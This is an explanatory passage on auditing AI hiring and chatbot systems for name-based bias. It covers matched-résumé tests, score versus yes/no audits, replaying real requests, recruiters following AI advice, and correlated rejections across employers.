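In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) argue that auditors should test the whole configured system, including the screening rules and the form of the answer. They wrote 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India and compared surnames associated with Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that the constitution protects, with other surnames. Across four models, they found no statistically significant difference in scores or shortlisting.

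Individual scores could still differ sharply. GPT-OSS-120B gave Pooja Nadar 55 out of 100 and Pooja Duraisamy 78 for the same software job with the same missing qualifications. For a legal job, another model scored the candidate with the protected group's surname 23 points higher. The researchers picked these examples after seeing thousands of scores, so the examples don't show a consistent preference. The differences could come from quirks of particular names or run-to-run variation, but the lower-scoring applicant could lose an interview either way.

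Yes-or-no answers can also hide a difference that numeric scores would show. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the résumé every time. A yes-or-no audit of that job could give a mean-difference score of zero because the model accepted everyone. Auditors should therefore check that decisions respond to qualifications before they interpret a lack of response to names.

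### Controlled tests and field evidence

Controlled tests remain useful because equal acceptance rates among real applicants can hide discrimination if one group is better qualified. Matched pairs avoid this problem because the two applicants have the same qualifications and differ only in the demographic cue. A score clearly different from zero shows that the cue affects decisions in at least one setting, even if the test doesn't resemble ordinary use.

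A score near zero needs more support as evidence of equal treatment in use, because there could be a gap in a setting that nobody tested. Havinga cites earlier research in which standard measures of bias did not reliably predict bias in more realistic tasks. Auditors can make a test more realistic and still keep the control that lets them identify a cause. Karvonen and Marks found their gaps with matched pairs, and Lukk's disguised tests used balanced designs.

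One way to test for equal treatment in use is to replay real requests. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) took the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new replies as if the user had a different name. Another language model compared the replies and flagged fewer than 0.1% of the pairs as reinforcing a harmful gender stereotype. The rate was higher for some tasks, and exceeded 2% when GPT-3.5-turbo wrote stories.

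An auditor who tests only one prompt may find a large gap or none, depending on its wording. ChatGPT took "ece" in the request "5 simple projects for ece" to mean either early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. How often it chose each meaning differed between users named Ashley and Anthony, but the difference vanished when the request said "some" instead of "5". The study concerns help for chatbot users, so its low rates are weak evidence about hiring, but the method would work there.

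An employer could run past applications through its actual system twice, once with a name from each of two groups, keeping the prompt, model version and cut-off the same. Suppose that changing the name alters 4% of decisions, half in favour of each group. About 860 independent applications would then give an 80% chance of showing that the true gap is smaller than 2 percentage points. The employer would also need to change pronouns and other obvious cues to match each name, and the test would still miss any bias triggered by colleges or wording that stayed the same.

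Replaying applications tests the software, but a recruiter may make the final decision. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with simulated AI advice that favoured some races. They followed the advice up to 90% of the time, so human review won't necessarily remove a model's bias. Employers could measure how the model's recommendation affects recruiters' decisions by randomly choosing which recruiters see it. Researchers could test the whole process by sending matched applications to employers that use a known screening system, as Kline and colleagues did with large companies.

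Records of real outcomes can help show where to look for unequal treatment. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites research on a recruitment platform where people from immigrant and minority backgrounds received 4% to 19% fewer contact messages than others. This gap could come from the platform's ranking, the recruiters or differences between the candidates. The platform could estimate how much names contributed to the gap through its software by rerunning the rankings with the names changed.

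Even an accurate score for one employer doesn't show what happens when many employers use similar models. If two employers each reject half of all applicants independently, a quarter of the people who apply to both are rejected twice, compared with half if both employers use the same model in the same way. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) estimates that correlated preferences among models lead to systemic exclusion rates of 12.2% to 21.7%, depending on the demographic group. To detect this, auditors would need to send the same applications through several employers' systems and compare how many people in each group are rejected by all of them.
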